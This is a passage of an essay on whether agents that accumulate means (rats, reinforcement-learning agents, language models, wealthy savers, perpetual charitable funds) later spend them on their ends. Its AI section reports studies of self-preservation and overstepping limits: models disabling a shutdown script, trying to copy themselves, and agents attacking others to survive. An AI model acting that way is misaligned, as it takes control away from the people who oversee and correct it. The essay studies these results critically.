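In *Sign tracking, but not goal tracking, is resistant to outcome devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) tested whether sign-trackers' interest in a cue depends on still wanting the food. They trained rats with a lever that signaled sugar, then made the rats ill after eating sugar, with the lever absent. When the lever came back, goal-trackers visited the sugar tray less, but sign-trackers approached the lever at least as much as before. Sign-trackers had become interested in the lever because it signaled sugar, but their interest no longer depended on wanting sugar.

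This is the clearest case among the animal experiments here of a means, or at least a signal, becoming valued for itself. Rats with the same training ended up in different groups, so individual differences also matter. It is less clear how much this tells us about wealth. A rat that gnaws a lever gains nothing it could reinvest, and the gnawing would put it at a disadvantage in a competition for resources.

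### Keys and chests

An AI system can acquire a similar habit. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and a training procedure strengthens those that lead to reward. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a simple maze video game with keys and locked chests. Each key could open only one chest. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened but none for picking up keys.

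During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and picking one up was always worthwhile. The researchers then put the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

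The researchers describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In training, this earned almost as much reward as caring only about chests, so there was little to favour one aim over the other. The agent could not learn to correct this once training had ended.

The agent may never have had an aim, and "collect keys" may be only a convenient description of a program that moves towards key-shaped objects. The experiment does not settle this, but the behaviour has the same origin and hurts performance under either description. In another of the paper's games, the agent had to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of the level during training. It learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it often ran straight past. Placing the coin at random in only a few per cent of the training levels made this failure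 much rarer.

### Language models and survival

Researchers have since asked whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, have begun to value resources or their own survival. Companies train these models first on vast amounts of human text, and later with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for giving answers that people like or for finishing tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem.

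*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared models that had learned mainly from rewards for finishing tasks with models that had learned mainly from people's approval. The models answered dozens of written tasks, and another model judged whether each answer pursued an intermediate goal that nobody had asked for. In one case, a model that was supposed to make money tried to copy itself. The models rewarded mainly for finishing tasks pursued such goals about twice as often as the others.

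The comparison is suggestive, but the models differed in more than their training, and writing about copying oneself is easier than doing it. It also doesn't show whether a model pursued copying as a means or as an end. If copies can earn money, making them is a sensible step towards the assigned goal, and a model might stop making them once it had enough money. The study by He and colleagues tested for the intermediate goals that Christiano expects of any capable planner, whatever its final goal.

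In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put models into a simulated world where each agent used up energy and died when it had none left. An agent could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack others, and nobody told it to survive. Agents reproduced and shared when energy was plentiful, but when it was extremely scarce, those running on the strongest models attacked others in more than 80% of cases. The researchers also told agents to fetch a treasure, and the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33% when a lethal poison zone lay in the way.

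Masumori and Ikegami think that initial training on human text gives models habits that favour survival. This is plausible, because people write a great deal about staying alive, and it would mean that the habits do not come from reinforcement. Several models may simply have been playing a creature in a survival story. Those that turned back from the poison also had a practical reason, since an agent that died could not bring back the treasure. Unlike the agent that hoarded keys, some agents shared when energy was plentiful, which suggests that gathering was still a means for them.

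A third experiment tested whether models would let people turn them off. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script to keep working, up to 97% of the time in some versions of the test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued that an early version of the test gave conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance stopped.

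Schlatter and his co-authors later tried clearer instructions on more models, and a few still interfered. Models also resisted more when told in the instructions that they would never run again, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to finish the problems. However, the results depended so much on wording that it is hard to attribute a stable aim to any of the models. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these three studies, so the percentages for these 2025 systems may not hold for later ones.

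None of these researchers ran the equivalent of the keys experiment. It would reward a model for a task in which some resource was always scarce, then give it far more of that resource than the task could use. If the model kept gathering more, across many tasks and wordings, that would be much better evidence than an attack during a famine that a means had become an end.

### Whether thinking about it would help

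While the sign-tracking rats and the agent with the keys were learning, the means and the end always came together, so nothing in their experience distinguished wanting one from wanting the other. The difference appeared only when an experimenter separated them, and the rats and the agent kept pursuing the means after it had stopped being useful.

That account doesn't fit every case. The raccoon inherited its rubbing behaviour, and training only attached it to a new object. Hsee's participants had no time to form a new desire in five minutes. They probably brought a rule from a life in which earning more is usually a good idea. Their behaviour therefore resembles the agent's, although they could drop the rule as soon as someone asked the right question. Nobody knows yet whether the language models have a lasting stand-in.

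A fund that waits for centuries resembles the mazes where keys were scarce. For two hundred years, "make the fund grow" and "help the patients" lead to the same decisions, so no one can tell which aim the trustees have learned until it is time to build the hospital, as with the treasurer who found a reason to wait. The analogy is loose because trustees can read the charter and the agent in the mazes could not.

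The coin game suggests a possible remedy, which is to separate the means from the end occasionally during training. A fund could build one small clinic every ten years, so that each generation of trustees has to give money up for patients. But regular spending in proportion to wealth adds up to a large loss over the centuries. The founder would have to weigh that loss against the risk that the trustees keep the whole fund and never open a hospital.

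Christiano's case for patience relies on agents that can see when a means has stopped being useful. The experiment with jokes supports him for people who still want the original end. A question they could answer in moments removed nearly all the surplus. Experience also helped, since people overearned less in their second session. Both remedies work by reminding people of an aim they still have.

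Experience and reflection would do less for someone whose aim has changed. The greedy participants overearned more even the second time, and if they really think pursuing wealth is important, they might reflect carefully and carry on. The sign-trackers held no opinion about the lever's importance, but it attracted them as much as ever after sugar was made repulsive to them. The mother in Allport's example, who came to love her child, would also reflect and refuse to go back to her first motives.

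So reflection and better planning correct a mistaken means only when the agent still wants the end that means served. An agent that wanted to open chests would use a better understanding of the maze to avoid collecting spare keys, while one that wanted keys would use it to collect them all sooner.

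## Surveys and wealth records on whether accumulators later spend

In laboratory experiments, greedy people kept working to earn more than they could use, but they had only a few minutes to decide what to do with their earnings. Wealth records cover whole lives, so they can show whether people who accumulate a lot later spend it, give it away or die with it.

Economists usually start from the life-cycle model, in which people save while they work and spend their savings in retirement. According to NBER's *Differential Mortality, Uncertain Medical Expenditures, and the Savings Decisions of the Elderly*, many elderly people instead keep large assets until very late in life.

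People with high lifetime incomes also seem to save a larger share of what they earn. Economists compare lifetime incomes rather than a single year's because a shopkeeper who has one very good year will save much of it, even if she isn't rich. The finding is disputed, and *Do the Rich Save More?* cites several studies in which the ratio of wealth to income is roughly the same at every level of lifetime income. If a surgeon earns five times as much as a nurse and retires with five times the wealth, she has probably saved about the same share of her income.

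### Why people hold on to wealth

Economists have three main explanations for why people keep so much. They may fear large medical bills, want to leave money to others, or value wealth for itself. One formula can hold all three. A retired woman chooses her spending each year to make the following sum as large as possible:

$$E\sum_t \beta^t S_t\,\big[\,u(c_t) + \theta\, v(w_t) + d_t\,\phi\, b(w_t)\,\big], \qquad w_t = (1+r)\,w_{t-1} + y_t - c_t - m_t$$

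Here $c_t$ is her spending in year $t$, $w_t$ is her wealth at the end of it, $y_t$ is her pension, and $m_t$ is her medical bills. She has a chance $S_t$ of being alive in year $t$ and a chance $d_t$ of dying at the end of it. As before, $\beta$ is the discount factor and $r$ the return on savings. $E$ is the average over bills she can't predict. The functions $u$, $v$ and $b$ measure her satisfaction from spending, holding wealth and leaving it to others.

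If she never has medical bills and both $\theta$ and $\phi$ are zero, this is the simple life-cycle model, and she plans to have nothing left at the oldest age she could reach. Uncertain medical bills give her a reason to keep a reserve. A positive $\phi$ means she wants to leave a bequest, and a positive $\theta$ means she gets satisfaction from her wealth every year, whether or not she ever spends it.

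Models with a positive $\theta$ are often called "capitalist spirit" models, after the sociologist Max Weber's theory of the attitudes behind capitalism. Luo, Nie and Zou note in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality* (2021) that macroeconomists increasingly use them. The models explain why the rich save more, provided that the satisfaction from each extra pound held fades more slowly than the satisfaction from each extra pound spent. For example, suppose the last pound a person spends in a year adds $1/c^2$ to her satisfaction and the last pound she holds adds $1/(2{,}500\,(w + £1\text{ million}))$, where $c$ is her spending that year and $w$ is her wealth.

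| Has at the start of the year | Spends | Holds | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | £50,000 | Nothing | 100% |
| £3.1 million | £100,000 | £3 million | 3.2% |
| £99.5 million | £500,000 | £99 million | 0.5% |

With the same tastes, a person of modest means spends everything and a very rich one spends almost nothing. At a 5% return, the richest person in the table would be about £4.5 million richer a year later.

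In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) argues that the richest households save too much for their only purpose to be future spending, whether by themselves or their heirs. He thinks the simplest model that fits has a positive $\theta$, which he interprets in two ways. People may value accumulation as an end, or wealth may bring them something while they hold it, such as power or social status. The formula is the same either way. For example, a founder who keeps her shares to stay in charge of her company would have bank records like a miser's, even though she is an instrumental acquirer.

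### Telling the explanations apart

How much wealth someone has at eighty is weak evidence of why they saved it, because each proposed motive can explain a large sum. Economists can learn more from choices in which the motives conflict, such as whether to buy an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life in exchange for a lump sum.

| Situation | Fears medical bills | Wants to leave a bequest | Values wealth for itself |
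|---|---|---|---|
| Gets generous medical insurance | Saves less | Little change | Little change |
| Has no children | Little change | Saves less, unless she has other heirs or a favourite charity | Little change |
| Can give money to her heirs early | Waits until her own needs are clear | Gives | Keeps it |
| Can buy an annuity | Buys it if the income would cover her bills | Keeps back what she means to leave | Refuses |

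*The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* compares households with and without children. The two groups have not differed significantly in how they save, which favours the explanation that people value wealth for itself over the explanation that they want to leave it to their children. It doesn't rule out saving for bequests, since childless people can leave money to nieces, friends and charities.

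The case that elderly people save to cover medical costs comes mainly from *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (De Nardi, French and Jones, 2010), which fits a model of retired single people to savings data from a survey of older Americans. Out-of-pocket medical bills rise quickly with age and income, and people with higher incomes tend to live longer. Earlier models based on medical risk had predicted that people would spend their savings much faster after seventy than they do. In the 2010 model, the risk of living long and needing expensive care is a key reason why many better-off elderly people save. De Nardi and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that this risk mattered more than the wish to leave bequests for many elderly people, but the published abstract omits that comparison.

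*Why Do Couples and Singles Save During Retirement?*, by De Nardi, French and colleagues, extends their earlier model to couples, whose savings tend to rise during retirement while those of single people fall. In the extended model, medical costs matter most for the savings of middle-income single people, and bequests matter for couples and high-income single people. Most households save more for medical bills than for bequests, but the households that hold most of the wealth do the reverse. These richer households matter more for who ends up with the world's resources.

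One of their results also bears on Carroll's explanation. They estimate that some money goes to heirs other than the surviving spouse when the first member of a couple dies, whereas a couple who cared only about holding wealth would leave everything to the survivor. However, surveys of retired people include few of the very rich, whose saving Carroll finds hardest to explain, so the two accounts may each be right about different people.

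Saving for heirs doesn't guarantee that anybody spends the money, since the heirs may save it for theirs. Keynes described a man who always puts off enjoyment to the future, and such a man would also leave a large estate.

### A promise to give half away

The Giving Pledge comes close to a public test of whether people who accumulate wealth later use it for good. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett launched it in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Nobody can enforce the promise, and the organisers don't track who has kept it.

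Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, tried to work it out from foundations' tax returns, press reports and donors' own announcements. They work for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on large fortunes. By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, 194 of them American. Collins and colleagues concentrated on the 57 American signers from the first year:

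| Situation in 2025 | Signers |
|---|---|
| Still billionaires | 32 |
| No longer billionaires, largely because of their giving | 7 |
| No longer billionaires, largely because their assets lost value or they left their companies | 4 |
| Dead | 14 |

The 32 who were still billionaires had a combined $908 billion, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation. Collins and colleagues describe this as growth of almost 19% a year, but they divided the total increase by fifteen years. Compounded, the growth is about 9.4% a year, or 6.7% after inflation. Because this is growth after gifts, they would have had to give away roughly another 9% of their wealth every year to stop getting richer. These figures leave out the seven who gave so much that they dropped off the list, so they overstate the original group's gains.

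On average, the 32 had given away 17.8% of their wealth. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half of their wealth, donating $4.76 billion and keeping $2.93 billion. The figures for the living can't show whether the rest will keep the promise, since patient donors and hoarders have similar giving records for decades.

Signers who have died provide a better test. Of the 22 Americans among them, eight had given at least half of their wealth, in life or through their estates. One of the eight, Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, gave away all of his $8 billion before he died. Thirteen others gave less than half, although some of their estates were still unsettled. Collins and colleagues do not account for the remaining signer. The average share given was 43%.

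### How the counting is disputed

The Giving Pledge objected, in a statement to Lutz (2025, *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge*), that the report by Collins and colleagues relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The objection about foundations is wrong, because private foundations received $164 billion of the $206 billion that the report counted. The data are incomplete, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, because donors don't have to disclose gifts through donor-advised funds or private companies.

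Their method also penalises people for giving early, which is what Collins and colleagues want them to do. They divide a person's total gifts by the sum of those gifts and the person's remaining wealth. If a signer had $2 billion in 2010, gave half of it away that year and saw the rest grow by 283%, she would now have $3.83 billion and a score of 21%. A signer who started with the same fortune but waited until 2025 to give half would score 50%.

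The formula for the dead may count bequests twice. It divides lifetime gifts plus bequests by the sum of lifetime gifts, bequests and final net worth. If final net worth includes the money left to charity, someone who gave nothing in life and left 90% of her fortune to charity would score 47% and fail.

According to Lutz's headline, only nine of the 256 billionaires followed through. Those nine, the Arnolds and the eight dead signers, come from a group of at most 65 whose giving Collins and colleagues examined. Nobody has published a comparable count for the other signers.

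Supporters and critics also disagree about when a gift counts as spending. About 80% of the money went to foundations, which may hold it for decades. The foundations set up by living signers paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, well above the legally required 5%. If only money that has reached working charities counts, signers have spent much less than the totals imply.

Fewer people now sign the Giving Pledge. According to a CNN count reported by Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) in December, 96 people joined in the first two years, and the Pledge's website listed only four new signers for 2026. The crypto executive Brian Armstrong's name disappeared from the list in 2024, and Larry Ellison of Oracle said in 2025 that he was amending his pledge to fund his own research institute. Shibu (2026), in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*, describes a campaign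 by the investor Peter Thiel to persuade about a dozen signers to withdraw. The economist Tyler Cowen welcomes the decline and, in *Good Riddance to the ‘Giving Pledge’* (2026), calls the pledge a vote for "affectation and image over substance". A spokesperson told CNN that the pledge had changed norms of generosity.

That claim is hard to test, because the people who signed may have already meant to give. Some people also give a lot without signing. The financier George Soros never signed, and by a Forbes estimate in Fortune (2026) he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett.

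### Buffett's fortune

In his pledge letter, Warren Buffett (2010) wrote that spending more than 1% of his fortune on himself and his family would not make them any happier, and he promised more than 99% to philanthropy. He was the kind of instrumental acquirer the optimistic argument describes. He thought he was better at making money than at giving it away, so he left most of the giving to the Gates Foundation and his children.

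Warren Buffett's fortune was worth $44 billion when he announced his giving plan in 2006. He had given away more than $76 billion in shares by the time he died, according to Business Standard's *How Warren Buffett made philanthropy the new endgame for billionaires*, while Associated Press (2026) puts the total at $66 billion. Either total exceeds his 2006 fortune, yet he still left more than $156 billion, about three and a half times what he had in 2006.

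One reason is that each year he gave the Gates Foundation 5% of the shares he had set aside for it and not yet given. Whenever the share price rose by more than about 5.3% in a year, the remaining shares were worth more than the full set had been before the gift. But he required the foundation to spend each year's gift in full by the following year, on top of its legal minimum.

In July 2026 he gave his three children until the end of 2034 to distribute the rest, so whether his accumulated wealth goes to good works now depends on their decisions. If they follow his instructions, he will be a strong example of someone who accumulated first and spent later, though giving it all away will have taken almost three decades from his first promise.

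### Whether wanting wealth makes people happy

Mill's defence of the miser depends on the miser enjoying his hoard. The psychologists Kasser and Ryan (1993), in *A Dark Side of the American Dream*, asked young people how much they cared about financial success, self-acceptance, close relationships and helping their community. Those who put money above the other goals tended to report less vitality and more depression and anxiety.

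Dittmar, Bond and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being*, combined results from 259 samples. On the most common scales, which cover beliefs about money, possessions and status, the average correlation between materialism and wellbeing was −0.19. For measures of how much people cared about money alone, it was between −0.08 and −0.11. These correlations are weak. Under a normal distribution, the more materialistic of two people picked at random would be the less happy one about 56% of the time at a correlation of −0.19, and about 53% of the time at −0.1.

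The strongest correlations, between −0.28 and −0.44, were with risky health habits, problem spending such as compulsive buying, and poor opinions of oneself. Compulsive buyers deplete their wealth, so high scorers on these scales are often very unlike the savers who come to hold most resources. Measures of caring about money alone come closer to describing a miser, and they have the weakest correlations.

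A correlation between materialism and low wellbeing also doesn't show which causes the other. Insecure or unhappy people may turn to money for comfort, and a poor childhood could cause both. Kasser and colleagues found in 2014 that people who became less materialistic over periods of up to twelve years tended to become happier. In a small trial, a course that encouraged teenagers to share and save raised self-esteem among those who had been most materialistic. These results support some influence of materialism on wellbeing, but they concern ordinary people with modest fortunes and don't rule out that some people hoard money and are content.

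### Savers who never grow old

A patient person with no interest in bequests spends her capital because she will die. If she expects to live twenty more years at a 5% return, she can spend about 8% of her starting fortune every year and finish with nothing. If she expected to live for ever, she could spend only 5% a year, which would leave her capital intact. The main puzzle about retired people is that they don't run down their wealth. The same behaviour wouldn't be puzzling in an agent that doesn't age, because it could hold its capital for ever and still care only about spending.

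An agent that never dies has $S_t = 1$ and $d_t = 0$ in the formula, so the bequest term disappears. It would need a reserve for dangers such as lawsuits, wars or repairs instead of medical bills, and it would always need one, whereas a retired woman needs hers only until she dies. Bequests would no longer explain its saving, and without a final year to observe, we could not tell the other two explanations for human saving apart.

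Death also makes people part with money they would never have chosen to spend. Kaplow points out in *Utility from Accumulation* that people who enjoy accumulating tend to save more and, in the long run, to give more than others do. They give more because they can't keep the money when they die, so an ageless miser would never reach the point of giving.

The effect on selection could be large. Suppose a family's fortune is inherited once every thirty years and 43% of it goes to charity each time, the average for the dead signers. The family would lose about 1.9% a year this way. An ageless acquirer with the same starting fortune, returns and spending would avoid that loss, and after 200 years the family would have about 2% as much as the acquirer. Taxes and division among several children would widen the gap.

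The records still show that people can want very little more for themselves once they are rich, and that giving can lag far behind a fast-growing fortune even when the wish to give is sincere. Those lessons could apply to an ageless agent with human-like aims. But most of the people in these records became extremely rich through a successful company or investment, so they were selected for luck and talent at least as much as for patience.

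Foundations are closer to ageless agents, because their charters can outlive the people who wrote them. In 2023, the 44 foundations set up by living 2010 signers held $120 billion.

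## Case histories of money set aside for later good

The foundations of Giving Pledge signers are young, but some older funds ran for a century or more under instructions to wait. Their records show what happened to the money and the donors' aims.

### Franklin's two thousand pounds

In 1785 a French mathematician wrote a parody of Benjamin Franklin's *Poor Richard's Almanack*, in which a man leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. According to the newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993), Franklin wrote back to thank him for a great idea. In 1789 Franklin added a codicil to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston, his birthplace, and Philadelphia, where he had made his fortune.

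Two friends had lent Franklin the money to set up as a printer, and he wrote in *Franklin's Will* that he wanted to be useful in the same way after his death. Each city was to lend its money at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and could find two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the principal every year, and the city would lend it out again. Unlike the hospital founder, Franklin didn't have to choose between spending and saving, because the money would help people while it grew.

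He also told the cities when to spend the money. He expected each fund to hold £131,000 after a hundred years, and the city was to spend £100,000 of that on public works. He expected the remaining £31,000 to grow to £4,061,000 over another century, for the city and its state to divide and use as they liked.

The table converts his forecast at $4.44 to the pound, the rate at which his executors paid Boston. Boston's figures come from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia* and Butterfield (1990), in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*. Philadelphia's come from Butterfield and Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*

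| | Forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first century | $582,000 | $391,000 (1891) | $172,000 (1907) |
| Paid out | $444,000 | $329,000 (1894) | $133,000 (1907) |
| Kept for the second century | $138,000 | $102,000 | $39,000 |
| After the second century | $18 million | $4.5 million (1990) | $2 million (1990) |

Together the funds reached 18% of the $36 million that Franklin had forecast.

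### Why the money fell short

Small differences in growth explain much of the gap. The accountant Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, calculated that Boston's fund grew by 4.46% a year in its first century. He converted the original £1,000 at a later gold value, but using the $4,444 that Boston received gives a rate nearer 4.6%. Growing less than half a percentage point a year below the forecast rate left the fund a third short of the forecast sum.

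Franklin's plan also relied on a steady supply of young craftsmen. Twenty-two applied in Boston in the first month, from trades including bricklaying, tanning and hairdressing. Then factories began to replace workshops, and fewer young men served apprenticeships or could find guarantors. By 1836 the managers had lent less than 6% of the fund to craftsmen, and they stopped making these loans after 1886. From 1827 to 1931 they kept most of the money with a life insurance company that the historian Bruce Yenawine, quoted by DeLeon, calls "a savings company for the rich".

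Philadelphia went on lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years. Yenawine thinks this was closer to what Franklin wanted. Another historian, Whitfield Bell, told Butterfield that Boston ended up with more because it had invested more wisely. The figures in the table support Bell's explanation only for the early period. After the payouts, Philadelphia's remaining money grew by about 4.8% a year and Boston's by about 4%, so Boston's lead comes entirely from its better first century.

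Inflation took a large part of the gains. Between 1959 and 1990, Boston's fund grew slightly less than threefold, from $1.6 million to $4.5 million, while American consumer prices rose about four-and-a-half-fold. Bell estimated that £2,000 in 1790 might have had the buying power of $1 million in 1990, though he warned that exact comparison is difficult. If neither city had paid anything out after the first century and the money had kept growing at the same rates, the two funds would have held about $28 million. Using Bell's estimate, that is growth of 1.7% a year after inflation. Consumer price indices put the original sum nearer $130,000 in 1990 money, which makes the rate about 2.7%.

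The hospital founder's money grew 17,300-fold in 200 years, but at 2.7% a year it would have grown about 200-fold. The two cautious city funds show how far a real fund can fall behind compound-interest projections even when no one steals from it, though they don't show what the best investors could have earned.

### Claimants and trustees

Boston's first payout was due in 1891, but Franklin's heirs sued that year and delayed it until 1894. The managers then chose a site for a trade school, and the city treasurer challenged their right to spend the money. In 1902 the mayor also went to court. The state's highest court found that the aldermen had been helping to run the fund without authority, because Franklin had named the town's "selectmen", an office that disappeared when Boston became a city. The court appointed new managers, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie matched the money, and the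 school opened in 1908, seventeen years after the payout was due. The money kept growing during the delay and reached almost $439,000 by 1907, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*.

A technical school was a sensible replacement for loans to apprentices. By 1958 it had over a thousand day and evening students and wanted the rest of Franklin's fund, worth $1.6 million. The state legislature and the city both agreed to hand it over early. The Supreme Judicial Court refused in 1960, holding that Franklin had meant to leave a gift to the people of 1991 as well as lend to craftsmen, and that the end of the loans was no reason to cancel the gift.

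That judgement is a rare case of a court protecting people who were unborn or still children from others who wanted their money. On the court's reading, the managers had been doing part of what Franklin asked by letting the fund grow, though they had lent nothing to craftsmen for decades.

The court ruled again in 1993, after the trust had expired, and awarded nearly $5 million to the city and the state (Nealon, 1993). The school's president told Nealon he had been counting on the money for 34 years. According to a later note on a university's copy of her article, based on a phone call to a dean at the school, the legislature then gave the school the money.

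Philadelphia's mayor first proposed to spend the city's fund on a party with the singers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. After public criticism he appointed a panel, which recommended grants for young people learning a trade. In 1993 a judge decided that most of the money should help the city's high school graduates enter trades, crafts and applied sciences. Pennsylvania's state government also took a share. The Franklin Institute, a science museum that had received the 1907 payout, records a further gift of $850,000 in its *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*.

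So Franklin's aim survived, although his method didn't. Yenawine (1995) is more critical in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*. He thinks the managers in both cities undervalued Franklin's belief that helping individuals become independent would strengthen the whole community, and that the trusts taught frugality but failed to promote industry.

Franklin's precise instructions made any departure from them easy to see. Departures are harder to see when founders leave their trustees more freedom. Edsel Ford set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with a charter that allows it to support almost any scientific, educational or charitable work for the public welfare. His son, Henry Ford II, resigned from its board in 1976. In his resignation letter, he complained that it was hard to find, in anything the foundation did, any recognition that capitalism had paid for it. Many people have since cited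 the letter as proof that foundations drift from their founders' purposes.

It is hard to say whether this one did, because its grants fitted the charter and the dispute was about attitudes the charter never mentioned. Narrow instructions may become impossible to follow, as those for Boston's fund did after 1886, while broad ones let later trustees decide what the money is for, and it is hard to prove those trustees wrong.

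### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, an English merchant who died in 1797, left a fortune to accumulate for his family. His will had no public purpose, but it changed the law for people who wanted to set money aside for one. According to an encyclopedia article on the resulting lawsuit, *Thellusson v Woodford*, he left land worth about £5,000 a year and more than £600,000 in other property. The income was to accumulate until all of his children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren alive at his death had died, and only then would his descendants inherit.

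The last of them died in 1856. At 5% a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million by then, and even at 3% it would have reached £3.4 million. The heirs received little more than Thellusson had left, because the estate had spent so much on legal and other expenses. In an 1833 House of Commons debate on a bill about the estate, the Solicitor General said that nobody except lawyers would suffer by the bill, according to Hansard.

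Costs therefore consumed nearly all of the estate's growth over 59 years. Beneficiaries who are paid every year have a reason to watch an estate's expenses. Thellusson's descendants had much less reason, since most of them knew they would die before they received anything, and they gained more from disputing who should inherit.

Thellusson's family alarmed legislators by showing them how much a wealthy merchant's money could grow through compound interest. In July 1800, three years after his death, Parliament passed an act restricting trusts that accumulated profits and delayed their use. With some exceptions for children, people could now have income accumulate only for their own lifetime or for 21 years after their death.

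English law now gives family trusts more freedom to accumulate income than it gives charities. In 2009 Parliament removed the limit for most private trusts in England and Wales, so a family can let income build up for as long as the trust may last, generally 125 years. For charities it kept a limit of 21 years or the founder's lifetime, unless a court or the Charity Commission allows longer.

### Donors who chose a closing date

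Other founders have thought it a mistake to wait. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up a fund in 1917. Between 1912 and 1930 his money helped to build five thousand schools for African Americans in eleven Southern states, according to a reader's letter in American Heritage's *Imaginative Philanthropy* (1994). He wanted to prompt local people to raise taxes for schools rather than depend permanently on charity.

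Rosenwald disliked endowments, which he called "perpetuities". He argued against them in the *Saturday Evening Post* and the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1929, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*. He thought that people who sought a kind of immortality through perpetual funds would fail, and My Jewish Learning's *Julius Rosenwald* quotes him as saying that "Real endowments are not money, but ideas." He ordered his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, well before his deadline.

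The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation* puts the fund's assets at $20 million in 1928 and $40 million just before the stock market crashed in 1929. If Rosenwald had invested the $20 million, spent none of it, and earned 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2.4 billion today in 1928 dollars. At the rates Franklin's funds earned, it would be worth between $100 million and $270 million. But that money could not have paid to teach children in the 1930s. The case for waiting depends on counting a school in 2026 as a substitute for one in 1930, which Rosenwald did not do.

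Chuck Feeney, who gave away his whole fortune, also wanted to see the results himself. His foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, closed in 2020, three years before he died. Bill Gates calls Feeney a hero in *My new deadline*, his 2025 announcement that the Gates Foundation will close on 31 December 2045. Its first charter had it closing several decades after Gates and his then wife, Melinda, died. Gates now thinks the foundation can reach its goals sooner, especially if it spends more on its main projects and gives its partners more certainty. He writes that there are too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people, and quotes Carnegie's line that a man who dies rich dies disgraced. In an interview reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Bill Gates announces 2045 closure of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, he said he was not looking after the money for "some weird legacy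 thing".

The Associated Press report *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025) values Gates's promised gift at about $107 billion and the foundation's existing endowment at $77 billion. If the combined $184 billion earned 5% a year after inflation, a perpetual foundation could spend $9.2 billion a year, while one that closed after twenty years could spend about $14.8 billion a year. Closing would raise yearly spending by 60% until 2045 and end it after that. Gates expects to spend more than $200 billion in total, which is cautious compared with the $295 billion that steady 5% returns would allow.

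A donor who sets a closing date gives up compound growth but avoids many of the older funds' problems. Gates, whose foundation is due to close in 2045, knows the people who will spend his money, so nobody will have to guess what he would have wanted in a world he couldn't imagine, as judges did with Franklin. But he could be wrong about what is urgent, and the mistake can't be corrected after the foundation has closed.

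### Rules that make holders spend

The 5% payout rule for American foundations is a compromise between saving and spending. Congress first required yearly payouts in 1969, partly because critics suspected that rich families were using foundations to keep control of companies while avoiding tax. A foundation can last forever under this rule, but it grows only if it earns more than it must give away.

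A fund that must pay out 5% of its assets each year stays the same size if it earns 5% after inflation. If it earns 2.7%, the better estimate of the return on Franklin's funds, it loses about nine-tenths of its value in a century. At 7% it grows by about 2% a year, so strong investors can still expand. The rule allows patient investing but removes most of its advantage.

A 1998 study for the Capital Research Center, an American think tank, argues that foundations should close within 25 years of their donors' deaths, but that donors, not the state, should make that choice. Supporters of the payout rule could answer that donors receive tax relief for their gifts, so the public has a claim to some of the benefit now.

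Legislators set these limits on charities and family trusts, but most companies have no comparable duty to pay out what they earn. Suppose a foundation and a company each earn 5% a year, and the foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year while the company reinvests everything. After a century the foundation has not grown, and the company is 131 times its original size, the same multiple that Franklin forecast for his £1,000. Limits meant to prevent hoarding may therefore slow the growth of holders who have promised to spend on others, but not of those who have made no such promise.

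The strategy-stealing assumption requires that the foundation be able to copy the company, but the law would also stop it from doing so openly. Its donors could put the money into a company instead and give away the profits later, but they would lose the tax relief and many of the legal safeguards that bind a charity to its purpose.

All of these limits also depend on a government strong enough to enforce them. Thellusson's family could not outvote Parliament, and Boston's managers obeyed the court that replaced them. An acquirer who had become more powerful than the government could ignore the limits, so legislators have a reason to act early, as Parliament did in 1800.

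### Funds that left no record

Franklin's two funds lasted for 200 years, but this doesn't show that careful founders can expect the same. We know about such funds largely because they survived or because people went to court over them. A fund that a dishonest treasurer emptied, or that a town quietly added to its budget, would have left little for historians to find.

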